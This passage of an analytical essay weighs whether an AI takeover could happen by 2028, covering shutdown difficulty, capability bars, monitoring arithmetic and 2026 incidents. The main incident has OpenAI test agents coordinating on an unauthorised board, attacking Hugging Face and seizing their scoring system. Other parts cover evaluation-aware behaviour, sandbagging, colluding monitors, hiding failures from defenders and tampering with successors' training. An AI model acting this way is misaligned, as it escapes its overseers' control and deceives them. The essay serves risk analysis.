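Alexander also describes a route that needs hardly any force. The AI behaves well, people use it for more and more work, and eventually it does most jobs and advises the people still working. By then, people have already given it much of what it would otherwise have had to seize. But Alexander sets his version in 2030, and the slow adoption of AI by businesses would probably push it later. If takeover had to wait until AI ran most of the economy, it would be very unlikely before the end of 2028.

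Christiano's near-term warning therefore depends on AI capable enough not to need those years of preparation. One objection is that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre would lack practical experience of the world. According to Patel, Christiano thinks even such a system could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from experience once it starts to act in the world. Current tests can't settle this, because they measure what models can do now, not how quickly a much better one would learn.

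Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. This is also a problem for all the tests. A system with something to hide could behave well under test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, so that its scores understate what it could do.

### Why people might fail to switch it off

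People could try to stop misbehaving AI by turning it off. AI runs on servers at known addresses, and it can't physically stop someone from cutting the power. Karnofsky agreed that this would make a takeover harder but didn't find it very reassuring. AI systems might use human allies to obtain their own servers, or secretly use their developer's servers while appearing to do their normal work. People might also hesitate to attack a site that could do serious damage in return, just as countries hesitate to attack small states with powerful weapons.

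Christiano worries that people wouldn't agree on what was happening. If a government tried to shut AI systems down by force, an ordinary person might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. Opponents of the government would have reason to suspect the government. An AI could encourage these suspicions without convincing everyone, because even a few weeks of argument might give it enough time.

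Confusion would matter more if AI improved quickly while people argued. Christiano described a scenario in which AI went from having fairly moderate effects to having superhuman ability in just a few months. Under Greenblatt's definition, interventions also have a few months to work, so in that scenario a plan that would have succeeded at the start of the period could be useless by the end.

Shutting AI down could also have serious downsides. Once a hospital, bank or army relies on AI, it can't switch the AI off without finding another way to do the work. According to BetaKit, Christiano pointed out that not using AI is risky while other people, companies and countries use it. A government that turned off its military AI might fear its rivals more than it feared the AI. People would also find it hard to judge whether a shutdown was necessary. Christiano expects that humans will soon have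 great difficulty following large parts of AI development, so they would rely on some AI systems to check others.

Switching off every AI system in the world would be extremely difficult, for the reasons Christiano gives, but it should be much easier to switch off one developer's newest model before customers depend on it. A takeover that started with an unreleased model would therefore have to avoid this easier shutdown first, probably by staying hidden.

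People could prevent a takeover without eliminating every rogue copy of an AI, as long as they kept enough control of chips, electricity and weapons to stop the remaining copies from gaining power.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is useful evidence because it happened outside a simulation. OpenAI had meant the agents in its security test to work in isolation. According to the METR and Redwood Research investigation published on 26 August, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

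The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them.

The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Christiano's lectures, the agents also gained control of the group of computers that OpenAI was using to evaluate them.

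The newsletter Against Moloch argues that the way AI agents organised themselves in that summer's incidents was more novel than the hacking. The agents repeatedly found ways to share information and help each other escape their restrictions. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its assignment, but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This makes Karnofsky's assumption about cooperation more plausible, because hundreds of agents worked together against the wishes of the company running them, without anyone telling them to. However, about 500 agents did not join the attack. All the agents also came from one developer and were in the same test, whereas Karnofsky's scenario requires cooperation between systems that belong to rival companies and do different jobs. An agent that copies its peers might also copy good behaviour if most of them behaved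 well.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and co-wrote the investigation with two others, discussed the incident in Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). The interview's subtitle describes the incident as possibly "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

Christiano believes the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents had a goal, ran into restrictions, cooperated to get around them, and took control of the system that judged their work. The two differences he names are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

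The first of these could follow from the same goal in a more capable system. An agent that controls its own score would have a reason to hide from the people who could restore the proper scoring program, mislead them or lock them out. In July, the agents were working against computer security, not OpenAI's staff. OpenAI might have needed much longer than a week to catch a system that also planned around the staff.

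The second missing element is a reason for an agent to want control of the company or the country, since controlling one evaluation is enough to get a perfect score on it. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that an agent that had secretly compromised its developer might keep extending its control to protect what it had already gained. Christiano thinks that a similar incident with a far more capable model could be hard to recover from, partly because a company might be unable to afford to undo the damage. Mowshowitz suspects that many people doubt this, and he considers it a key point of disagreement.

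The doubters have a reasonable case, because once an agent had its high score, cooperation in the formula above would be worth nearly as much to it as success, so it might stop. Christiano's argument is stronger for systems rewarded in training for projects that last months, because they would have more to lose from a shutdown and more time to prepare for one.

The incident provides more evidence about whether AI would attempt a takeover than about whether it could succeed. The agents broke into one company's systems, and people regained control within about ten days. That is well within the few months Greenblatt's definition allows, so on this evidence the agents were far below the bar.

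## Why might takeover need more capability than expected?

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. AI's skills are improving quickly, but skill may not be enough for a takeover, because AI depends on people to keep it running, intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, defenders have AI too, and long plans tend to go wrong.

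### People run the power stations

AI needs people to run the power plants, as Alexander pointed out, and for other work too. Data centres usually have backup generators, but the fuel runs out within days. People also have to fix cooling systems when they break. Chips last for years, but replacing them takes factories that depend on suppliers in many countries.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US research institute RAND studied whether AI could kill every human, a harder task than takeover, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for a counterexample in three areas.

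| Case | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or irradiate all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Even a 99.99% lethal disease would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and some communities would isolate themselves | Possible, likelihood unknown |
| Heating the planet | AI would have to arrange the secret production of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's role in it is unclear |

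Vermeer's team concluded that AI could cause human extinction only if it had that aim, controlled key physical systems, could persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep going without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. But for now the need for maintainers is a serious obstacle. In RAND's disease scenario, AI might spray viruses from drones, but once enough people had died, the infrastructure it relies on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

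But a takeover doesn't require killing everyone, as the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly 0.01%. The group adds that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do the physical work.

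The 0.01% figure makes conquest look too easy, because the German army had already invaded and could credibly threaten to bomb other cities. An AI would need a comparable threat. Still, the objection removes the most demanding item on RAND's list, the ability to survive without people. An AI that wanted power wouldn't need that ability as long as enough people kept working.

Those workers would have some leverage over the AI. Dutch railway staff kept the trains running for most of the German occupation, and when they went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own staff. An AI without capable robots would have no replacements to bring in. If electricity workers could stop it by going on strike, humans could still take back control, so the takeover would not be complete. But the workers would have to know that they were working for an AI, and organise without it finding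 out.

Robots could eventually remove this weakness. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it adds that good security practice could reduce the risk. But few robots are likely to be able to repair an electrical transformer by 2028. AI's physical dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt that it could hold power by 2028 if people refused to cooperate, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could seize power from people who didn't realise what was happening.

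### Intelligence is not the same as power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters focus on intelligence when they should focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. People became powerful mostly by building tools and institutions, so a brilliant system that has neither might be able to do very little.

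Kapoor made the same point on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. He argued that even capable systems need people and institutions to make choices that give them real-world power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Narayanan say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. This leaves many chances to limit what AI can do, and they expect that to stay true even if AI starts to improve itself.

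Takeover might need more capability than expected because cautious institutions adopt AI slowly. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe. If other important institutions are as careful, AI won't control much by 2028.

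Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that extra intelligence would help much with some of the tasks a takeover involves. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI is vastly better than people at chess, but chess has no hidden information or luck. If a general's loyalty in a crisis is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even the best possible forecaster will be wrong half the time, and any plan that depends on the forecast will fail as often.

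The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. Doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, and 76% of those in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI at least several times a week. The US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

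The forecasters concede that factories will take longer. Their scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it, and a superintelligence could then help them get around obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. This last step assumes AI would be very good at influencing people, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

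The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If self-driving cars needed decades, it was probably because the software learned too little from each mile, and future AI might learn more. It could likewise learn more about people from conversations, of which ChatGPT had hundreds of millions a day.

Better learning can't make a truly random event predictable. But an AI may not need to predict events months ahead if it can react to them faster than its opponents. For example, it could prepare for a general to take either side and act as soon as he chose.

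The evidence on persuasion is mixed. AI has beaten professional canvassers at raising donations, as the previous section described, so trained humans are not at the limit of how persuasive it is possible to be. Donating costs money, but few donors would say it was against their interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still hold for the kind of persuasion that a takeover needs.

The attack on Hugging Face is more of a problem for their view, because nobody had deployed those agents and no institution had chosen to give them access to another company's systems. Limits outside the AI still stopped them in the end, because OpenAI's staff controlled the computers.

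*Precedents for the unprecedented* uses the Norman conquest as an example of a small group taking over a large society. In 1066, a few thousand Normans and their allies defeated the army of a much larger kingdom at Hastings, then reorganized its landholding, law and church under their own control. The essay suggests that a superintelligence could have a similar advantage over humanity. But the Normans arrived with horses and weapons, and they were lucky in their timing, because the English were tired from defeating a Norwegian invasion a few weeks earlier. Collections of successful conquests also leave out most attempts, including failures like the Norwegian invasion.

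The argument about power is most convincing against takeovers that require institutions to hand over control voluntarily. It is less convincing against an AI that can hack its way in, and hacking is the area where AI's abilities are best documented.

### Defenders have AI too

An AI attempting a takeover would face people who had their own AI, owned the data centres and had armies. Zack Korman, a security engineer whose start-up uses AI to monitor AI agents, told Shapira that humanity could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". When Shapira proposed a billion minds thinking ten times as fast as people, Korman still picked humanity. Without better software, the largest site planned for early 2028 could run only a few million copies.

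Korman expects AI security failures to do real harm but not to kill everyone, so he thinks people will get chances to respond. For example, someone at another company might notice OpenAI's systems misbehaving and warn OpenAI. If OpenAI could no longer stop them, Donald Trump could order a drone strike. Shapira objected that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies who had an emergency shutoff button to press.

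Korman's response requires somebody to notice the problem, convince the company or the government, get a decision and carry it out in time. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of working, all four would work only 41% of the time. The real figure could be much higher because defenders can try again and many organisations could raise the alarm, but an AI working to delay them would lower it.

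Competition between AI systems might also keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. Prakash Narayanan (not Arvind Narayanan), a former investment banker who comments on AI online, calls AI a "multiplayer game". He told Shapira that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that the physical world moves too slowly for one system to take control of the future. He thinks this even though he expects recursive self-improvement within a year.

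His confidence applies to a narrower question than takeover. He puts the chance of doom by 2050 at zero, but also sees a 5% chance that by then every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon. The cost of building data centres is also weak protection against an AI that takes over existing ones, such as those OpenAI has already finished.

Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues for giving many people access to powerful AI. Defenders could then secure their own systems, and researchers could use each company's AI to check the others'. He says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material extinction risk by itself. His argument therefore partly assumes that the capability bar for takeover is high, so it can't also be evidence for that assumption.

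Rivals check each other best when they are about equally capable. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a leading company, OpenBrain, whose two competitors are one month behind at the start of 2027. If AI were improving at twice its historical rate, a month's lead would equal two months of ordinary progress, which probably wouldn't be decisive. At 20 times the historical rate, the same lead would equal more than a year and a half. A fast software intelligence explosion could therefore weaken this check.

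A developer with close competitors also risks losing its lead if it shuts down a dangerous system. In one ending of the original *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain discovers that its best model is misaligned and turns it off. Its competitors are a month behind, so it would lose its lead if it needed more than a few weeks to build a safe replacement.

AI systems that check one another might also cooperate against humans. People could try to prevent this by choosing which systems watch each other and rewarding those that report a plot. An online essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that systems with no loyalty to each other might still unite. One argument it treats as plausible is that they could inspect each other's code to see whether a promise to cooperate was genuine. Today's models can't do this reliably, and neither can their developers,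 since a model is billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. But hundreds of agents cooperated in the Hugging Face attack without any such guarantee.

A varied group of AI monitors is more likely to report a plot than a group of identical copies. Suppose, for illustration, that ten monitors see evidence of a plot and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are copies of one model and all make the same decision, that chance is 80%. For monitors from different companies, it should be closer to 11%, although companies train their models on similar data with similar methods.

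Even real rivals can agree at someone else's expense. *Precedents for the unprecedented* also discusses the Scramble for Africa, in which several technologically superior powers took over most of the continent. These powers competed fiercely, but this did little to protect Africans because none of the powers was on their side. Competition among AI systems would protect people only if at least some of the strong systems were loyal to people or obeyed them.

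### A long plan has many chances to fail

AI systems often perform impressively and then make a basic mistake. Arvind Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* list this gap between capability and reliability as one obstacle to turning a good model into a useful product. It could be an even bigger obstacle to a takeover, which might require dozens of steps that all have to work.

If a plan has n steps and each works with probability p, the whole plan works with probability pⁿ. With 50 steps at 98% each, that is

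0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

An AI that almost never failed at any single step would therefore fail at the whole plan nearly two times in three.

METR estimates that an early Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, at a 50% success rate, which gives a rough idea of how far models are from carrying out long plans reliably. If errors occur at a constant rate, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would be 98% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. Fifty of those shorter tasks would take a person about three working days. The 16-hour figure would have to double about six times before a model had even odds of completing a plan that would take a person 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

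But this calculation assumes that every error is final. If the AI could retry each failed step once, and the second attempt was as likely to work as the first, each step would fail only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). The plan would then succeed 98% of the time.

Some failures can't be retried because they alert the defenders. Let d be the share of failures that expose the plan and end it. If the AI can retry after all the others, the chance that it completes a step before being exposed is

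p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

The table raises this to the power of 50.

| Chance that each attempt works | Every failure exposes the plan | Half do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.3% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7% | 58% |
| 98% | 36% | 60% | 90% |

An AI that fails one attempt in ten but usually goes unnoticed does better than an AI that fails one in 50 and always gets caught. This makes hiding mistakes about as important as avoiding them. Good monitoring could therefore greatly increase the capability needed for a takeover. If defenders noticed half of all failures instead of a tenth, the chance of success for the AI in the middle row would fall from 58% to 7%.

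Error correction could help the AI as well. Three copies might work on each step separately and go with the majority. If each copy had a 98% chance of getting a step right and the copies made their mistakes independently, this would raise the chance of completing all 50 steps from 36% to 94%. In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

The 36% is also too low if nobody knows how reliable the AI is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 99.9% or 96.1% reliable per step, which averages 98%. The plan succeeds 95% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second, for an average of 54%. Success at one step is evidence that the AI is good enough for the next, so treating the 50 steps as independent exaggerates the difficulty.

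The need for a long chain of steps is therefore a strong argument against a takeover by AI that works like today's agents in a well-monitored environment, but a weak one if the AI can recover from its mistakes without being noticed.

### Why the bar might be lower than expected

A takeover plan needs fewer steps if people have already given the AI access. In one of RAND's nuclear scenarios, a government deliberately brings AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, so the AI never has to break in. If existing access removed half of the 50 steps above, and each step had a 98% chance of success, the plan's chance of success would rise from 36% to 60%.

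Access to ordinary infrastructure could be enough for a takeover. Another RAND study includes a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. Such an AI could gain leverage without any weapons by threatening to cut off a city's water. The Existential Risk Observatory also notes that RAND's report treats two nuclear dangers as serious even though neither would kill everyone. AI could deceive the people who can authorise a launch, or it could gain control of nuclear systems. Either could help an AI take power by intimidation.

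Human allies would further reduce the capability an AI needs for takeover by supplying physical labour, passwords and legal authority. Many might not know they were helping. An engineer who received a normal-looking work order and a normal salary would have no reason to refuse, so the AI's dependence on human workers would protect people much less.

Security is also often weaker than the argument from defence assumes. In July 2025 the social network X released an update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. According to the AI Futures Project, nobody had tested the update. The table above assumes that an AI loses once people notice a serious failure, but X took Grok down only briefly after this one, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

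## How much time would a slower pace or a higher bar buy?

Nobody can measure how far today's AI is from the capability bar. But we can still work out how much time a longer distance would add, because that depends mostly on how fast AI is improving. The model below illustrates this with invented distances and is not a forecast.

### A model of the time to the bar

Let D be the distance to the bar, measured in years of AI progress at the historical rate. Two years of progress is a lot. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo or search the internet. Two years later, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire messaging app. If D is 2, takeover-capable AI is another improvement of that size away.

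Let s be today's pace as a multiple of the historical rate, and suppose the pace grows exponentially at rate g. After t years, AI has made this much progress:

s × (e^(gt) − 1) / g

Setting this equal to D and solving for t gives

time to the bar = ln(1 + gD/s) / g

The table uses s = 1.7, the AI-driven pace that Lifland and colleagues inferred for November 2026. If the pace was 1.2x in May, as one version of their model assumes, g is about 0.70 a year, so the pace doubles roughly once a year.

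| Pace of progress | D = 2 | D = 4 | D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing from 1.7x (g = 0.70) | 0.86 years | 1.39 years | 2.1 years |
| Stays at 1.7x | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |
| Returns to the historical rate | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Halves every year from 1.7x (g = −0.70) | 2.5 years | Never | Never |

If the pace keeps growing, doubling the distance from 2 to 4 years adds only about six months, because AI covers the extra distance last, when progress is fastest. When AI reaches the bar, the pace is s + gD, which is 3.1 times the historical rate for D = 2 and 4.5 times for D = 4. One more year of distance would then take about four months in the first case and less than three in the second.

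Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the same pattern in a more detailed 2023 model. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to 100%, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

A higher bar helps much more if progress also slows. If D = 2 and the pace is growing, doubling the distance alone adds about six months, and holding the pace at 1.7x alone adds about four. Doing both adds 18 months, because the pace no longer grows while AI covers the extra distance.

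In the little over two years from November 2026 to the end of 2028, AI would make more than eight years of progress if the pace kept growing. A higher bar alone would then prevent a takeover through 2028 only if it were more than eight years of progress away. If the pace stayed at 1.7x, a bar about 3.6 years of progress away would be enough. If the bar were two years of progress away (D = 2), AI would reach it before the end of 2028 even at the historical rate.

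The last row of the table is the only one in which AI may never arrive. If the pace halves every year, all future progress adds up to about 2.4 years at the historical rate. For the pace to fall that far, human research would have to slow down too, for lack of ideas or money. A fading contribution from AI wouldn't be enough, because people were already improving AI at the historical rate before AI helped much.

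### How far to trust the numbers

Mowshowitz warns on thezvi that small changes in how fast AI accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. METR's range for the AI-driven pace runs from 1.24x to 2.6x. If the May figure is still 1.2x, covering a distance of D = 4 takes 2.9 years at the low end and about nine months at the high end. Uncertainty about the pace can therefore affect the timing more than doubling the distance would.

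Christiano thinks the acceleration could be much sharper than in this model. Raj reports him saying that fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Algorithms would then be improving almost 20 times as fast. If they accounted for half of all progress, the overall pace would be about ten times the historical rate, and AI would make an extra year's worth of progress at that historical rate in about five weeks.

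Naam calculates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If so, the pace would probably soon stop growing. He also found a gap between benchmarks and real work, which could make D larger. If he is right on both points, the D = 4 example would take between 2.4 and 4 years instead of 1.4.

### When a delay becomes prevention

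An extra year prevents a takeover only if people use it to lower the risk. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the argument about an explosion matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models how long it is worth waiting. He assumes that the chance of catastrophe falls gradually as safety research advances. The longest waits are worthwhile when that research moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves little when research is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is very fast.

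For example, suppose the risk today is 50%. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, an 18-month delay lowers it to 43%. If research halves the risk each year, the same delay lowers it to 18%.

Bostrom also considers the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. He would accept very high risks to achieve that, but he bases this on a model that includes only people alive now. In earlier work, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who gives weight to all future generations.

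*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what people might do with different amounts of time. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, and uses it to prepare a quick and possibly "janky" handover of safety work to AI.

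By that standard, the six months from doubling the distance would be enough for Plan C, and the 18 months from a higher bar and a steady pace would be enough for Plan B. But Greenblatt's plans assume that somebody controls how the extra time is used. If the bar turned out to be higher than expected, nobody would know in advance that they had an extra six months, and companies might use them to make AI more capable. Mowshowitz advises having plans that work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later.

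Extra time is probably most useful near the capability bar, when researchers can study systems similar to the dangerous ones. Bostrom often favours moving quickly towards very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reaches a similar conclusion for a company with only months to spare. The company would accept some risk of losing control before the planned pause in order to keep more time for making the handover safe.

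A short delay may also end without showing whether a model is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test its Astra model. The testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When they told it someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

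Better defences could turn a delay into prevention by raising the bar. Suppose D starts at 2, and each year people strengthen security enough to raise the bar by one year of historical progress. If AI keeps accelerating, it reaches the bar only about four months later than it otherwise would. If the pace stays at 1.7x, AI reaches the bar after 2.9 years instead of 1.2. At the historical rate, AI never reaches it. The same security work therefore achieves far more when AI is improving slowly, although thieves could undo the benefit by stealing a model and developing it faster.

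The AI Futures Project argued in July that a slower timeline would give governments more time to work out policy, and would also ease job losses and the concentration of power, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Do thresholds change the outcome?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares think the speed of AI progress won't change the outcome. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

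*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book, says that AI progress may look smooth but that smooth progress can have sudden effects. In a nuclear reactor, adding a little uranium can push the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it. The reaction then runs away instead of dying out. The authors suspect that human intelligence crossed such a threshold, since human brains are mostly larger versions of chimpanzee brains. They don't know whether AI will cross one too, or how close it is.

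Their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. They see thresholds as a reason to act soon, because there may be little time left once the danger is obvious.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that humanity gets only one chance to align superintelligence. Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, answers that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, developers will get more than one chance because they can learn from the failures of weaker systems. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious in 2023 for trying to break up a journalist's marriage, and by 2025 that kind of open hostility was extremely rare in ChatGPT. Collier grants that the methods that fixed this may not work on much more capable AI.

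*Contra Collier on IABIED* compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Experience with earlier spacecraft would help, but people would still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid. Similarly, researchers would learn something from a weak AI that tried to take over and failed, but they still wouldn't have worked with an AI that could succeed.

The disagreement is therefore about how well lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI. A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Similarly, the conditions in which mistakes kill everyone may be similar enough to safer conditions for the lessons to carry over.

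The time-to-bar model suggests one reason speed should affect this. Suppose a company trains a new model every three months. With D = 4 and a growing pace, the last model before the bar would be about a year of historical progress behind the first one above it. At the historical rate, it would be three months behind. Lessons from the weaker model are more likely to hold across the smaller gap. Raising the bar without slowing progress makes the gap slightly larger, because AI is improving faster by the time it reaches the bar.

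Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right that alignment is too hard to solve even with many small steps, but they don't support that claim well enough in their book. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a researcher who used to work with them objects that superintelligence might arrive decades from now, after years of experience with powerful AI. They say almost nothing in the book about why that experience wouldn't help. The researcher thinks the years before superintelligence will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

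### Catastrophes below the bar

A high bar makes a takeover attempt more likely to fail, but a failed attempt could still kill many people. An AI might overestimate its chances. It might also attempt a takeover despite a low chance of success if its developer were about to replace it with a model with different aims, because it would have little to gain from cooperating.

Killing people is also easier than ruling them, because the AI would not need to be capable of running anything afterwards. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Smith sees a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people on Earth within the next decade or two. He thinks it may hardly matter whether a rogue AI, a doomsday cult or a single nihilist releases them. A high bar for takeover would give no protection against this, but a slower pace could leave time to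 tighten security around biological laboratories.

A more patient AI below the bar might wait. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in which thousands of AI systems behave well until they calculate that they could win by force. An AI that does research could also influence its successors, for example by tampering with their training so that they share its aims. People might then pass the point of no return long before any system reached the bar.

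Suppose AI could corrupt its successors undetected after as much further progress as the historical rate would bring in 18 months. At that rate, people would have 18 months to prevent this. If progress kept accelerating, they would have about eight months whether the capability bar was at 2 or at 4, so a higher bar would add no useful time.

People who seize power with AI's help don't have to wait for AI to reach the higher bar either. They already have the money, passwords and legal authority that an AI acting alone would need to obtain, so weaker AI could be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes an ending in which developers do align superintelligence, and power goes by default to a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch. They are too divided to impose a crushing dictatorship, but the essay calls the result "technofeudalism".

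Humans might also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society to the point of existential catastrophe. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably satisfied. As AI replaces human work and thinking, that dependence weakens, and so do the formal controls that people operate. This requires neither a breakthrough nor an AI that wants power. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* also calls it plausible that people will hand control to AI that is well below superintelligence.

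A lasting slowdown might interrupt this process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But even if progress stopped, companies could spend years finding new uses for existing models, so humans might still lose some influence during a pause. A higher capability bar would make no difference, because no AI system would have to seize power itself.

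## Could a sudden event avert disaster?

Slower research or a higher capability bar would delay a takeover gradually, and people might not notice. A sudden event could interrupt AI development within weeks. A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI incident short of catastrophe, could prompt governments to shut down AI development. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and a financial crash could cut off funding. Researchers might also find a reliable way to check whether an AI system is misaligned, which would reduce the danger without anything going wrong first.

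### How a warning shot could prevent a takeover

Korman, the security engineer, told Shapira that smaller disasters would give people "an opportunity to stop things". A failed takeover attempt would be especially convincing, because nobody could then argue that AI systems would never try.

An AI that plans well wouldn't attempt a takeover it expected to fail. If AI systems learn to hide their aims and judge their chances before they can take over, the first serious attempt anyone sees could succeed.

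*Preparing for a warning shot* gives a reason to expect clumsy takeover attempts anyway. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model might expect to lose its aims before it is strong enough to win. In the earlier example, where success is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth 0, cooperation might then be worth 5 instead of 60. The AI would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 5%, and most attempts at odds that low would fail.

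A failed attempt helps only if somebody detects it, traces it to an AI system, convinces people who can respond, and gets them to do so before AI improves much further. The attack on Hugging Face gives an idea of how long this takes.

| Event | Date | Days after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems | 19 July 2026 | 8 |
| OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
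| OpenAI tells the public | 21 July | 10 |
| News of OpenAI's first training pause | 18 August | 38 |
| AI companies sign a White House accord | 29 September | 80 |
| Deadline for minimum internal controls under the accord | 31 January 2027 | 204 |

OpenAI called the episode "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world", according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*. The controls would arrive in time if AI changed little in seven months, but they would be too late in Christiano's scenario, where AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months.

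### What the incidents of 2026 led to

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of the year's incidents, and other outlets add more:

- Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a security test in May. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.
- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.
- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
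- Meta's Muse got onto the internet during a test because of a configuration mistake, and hacked another company.
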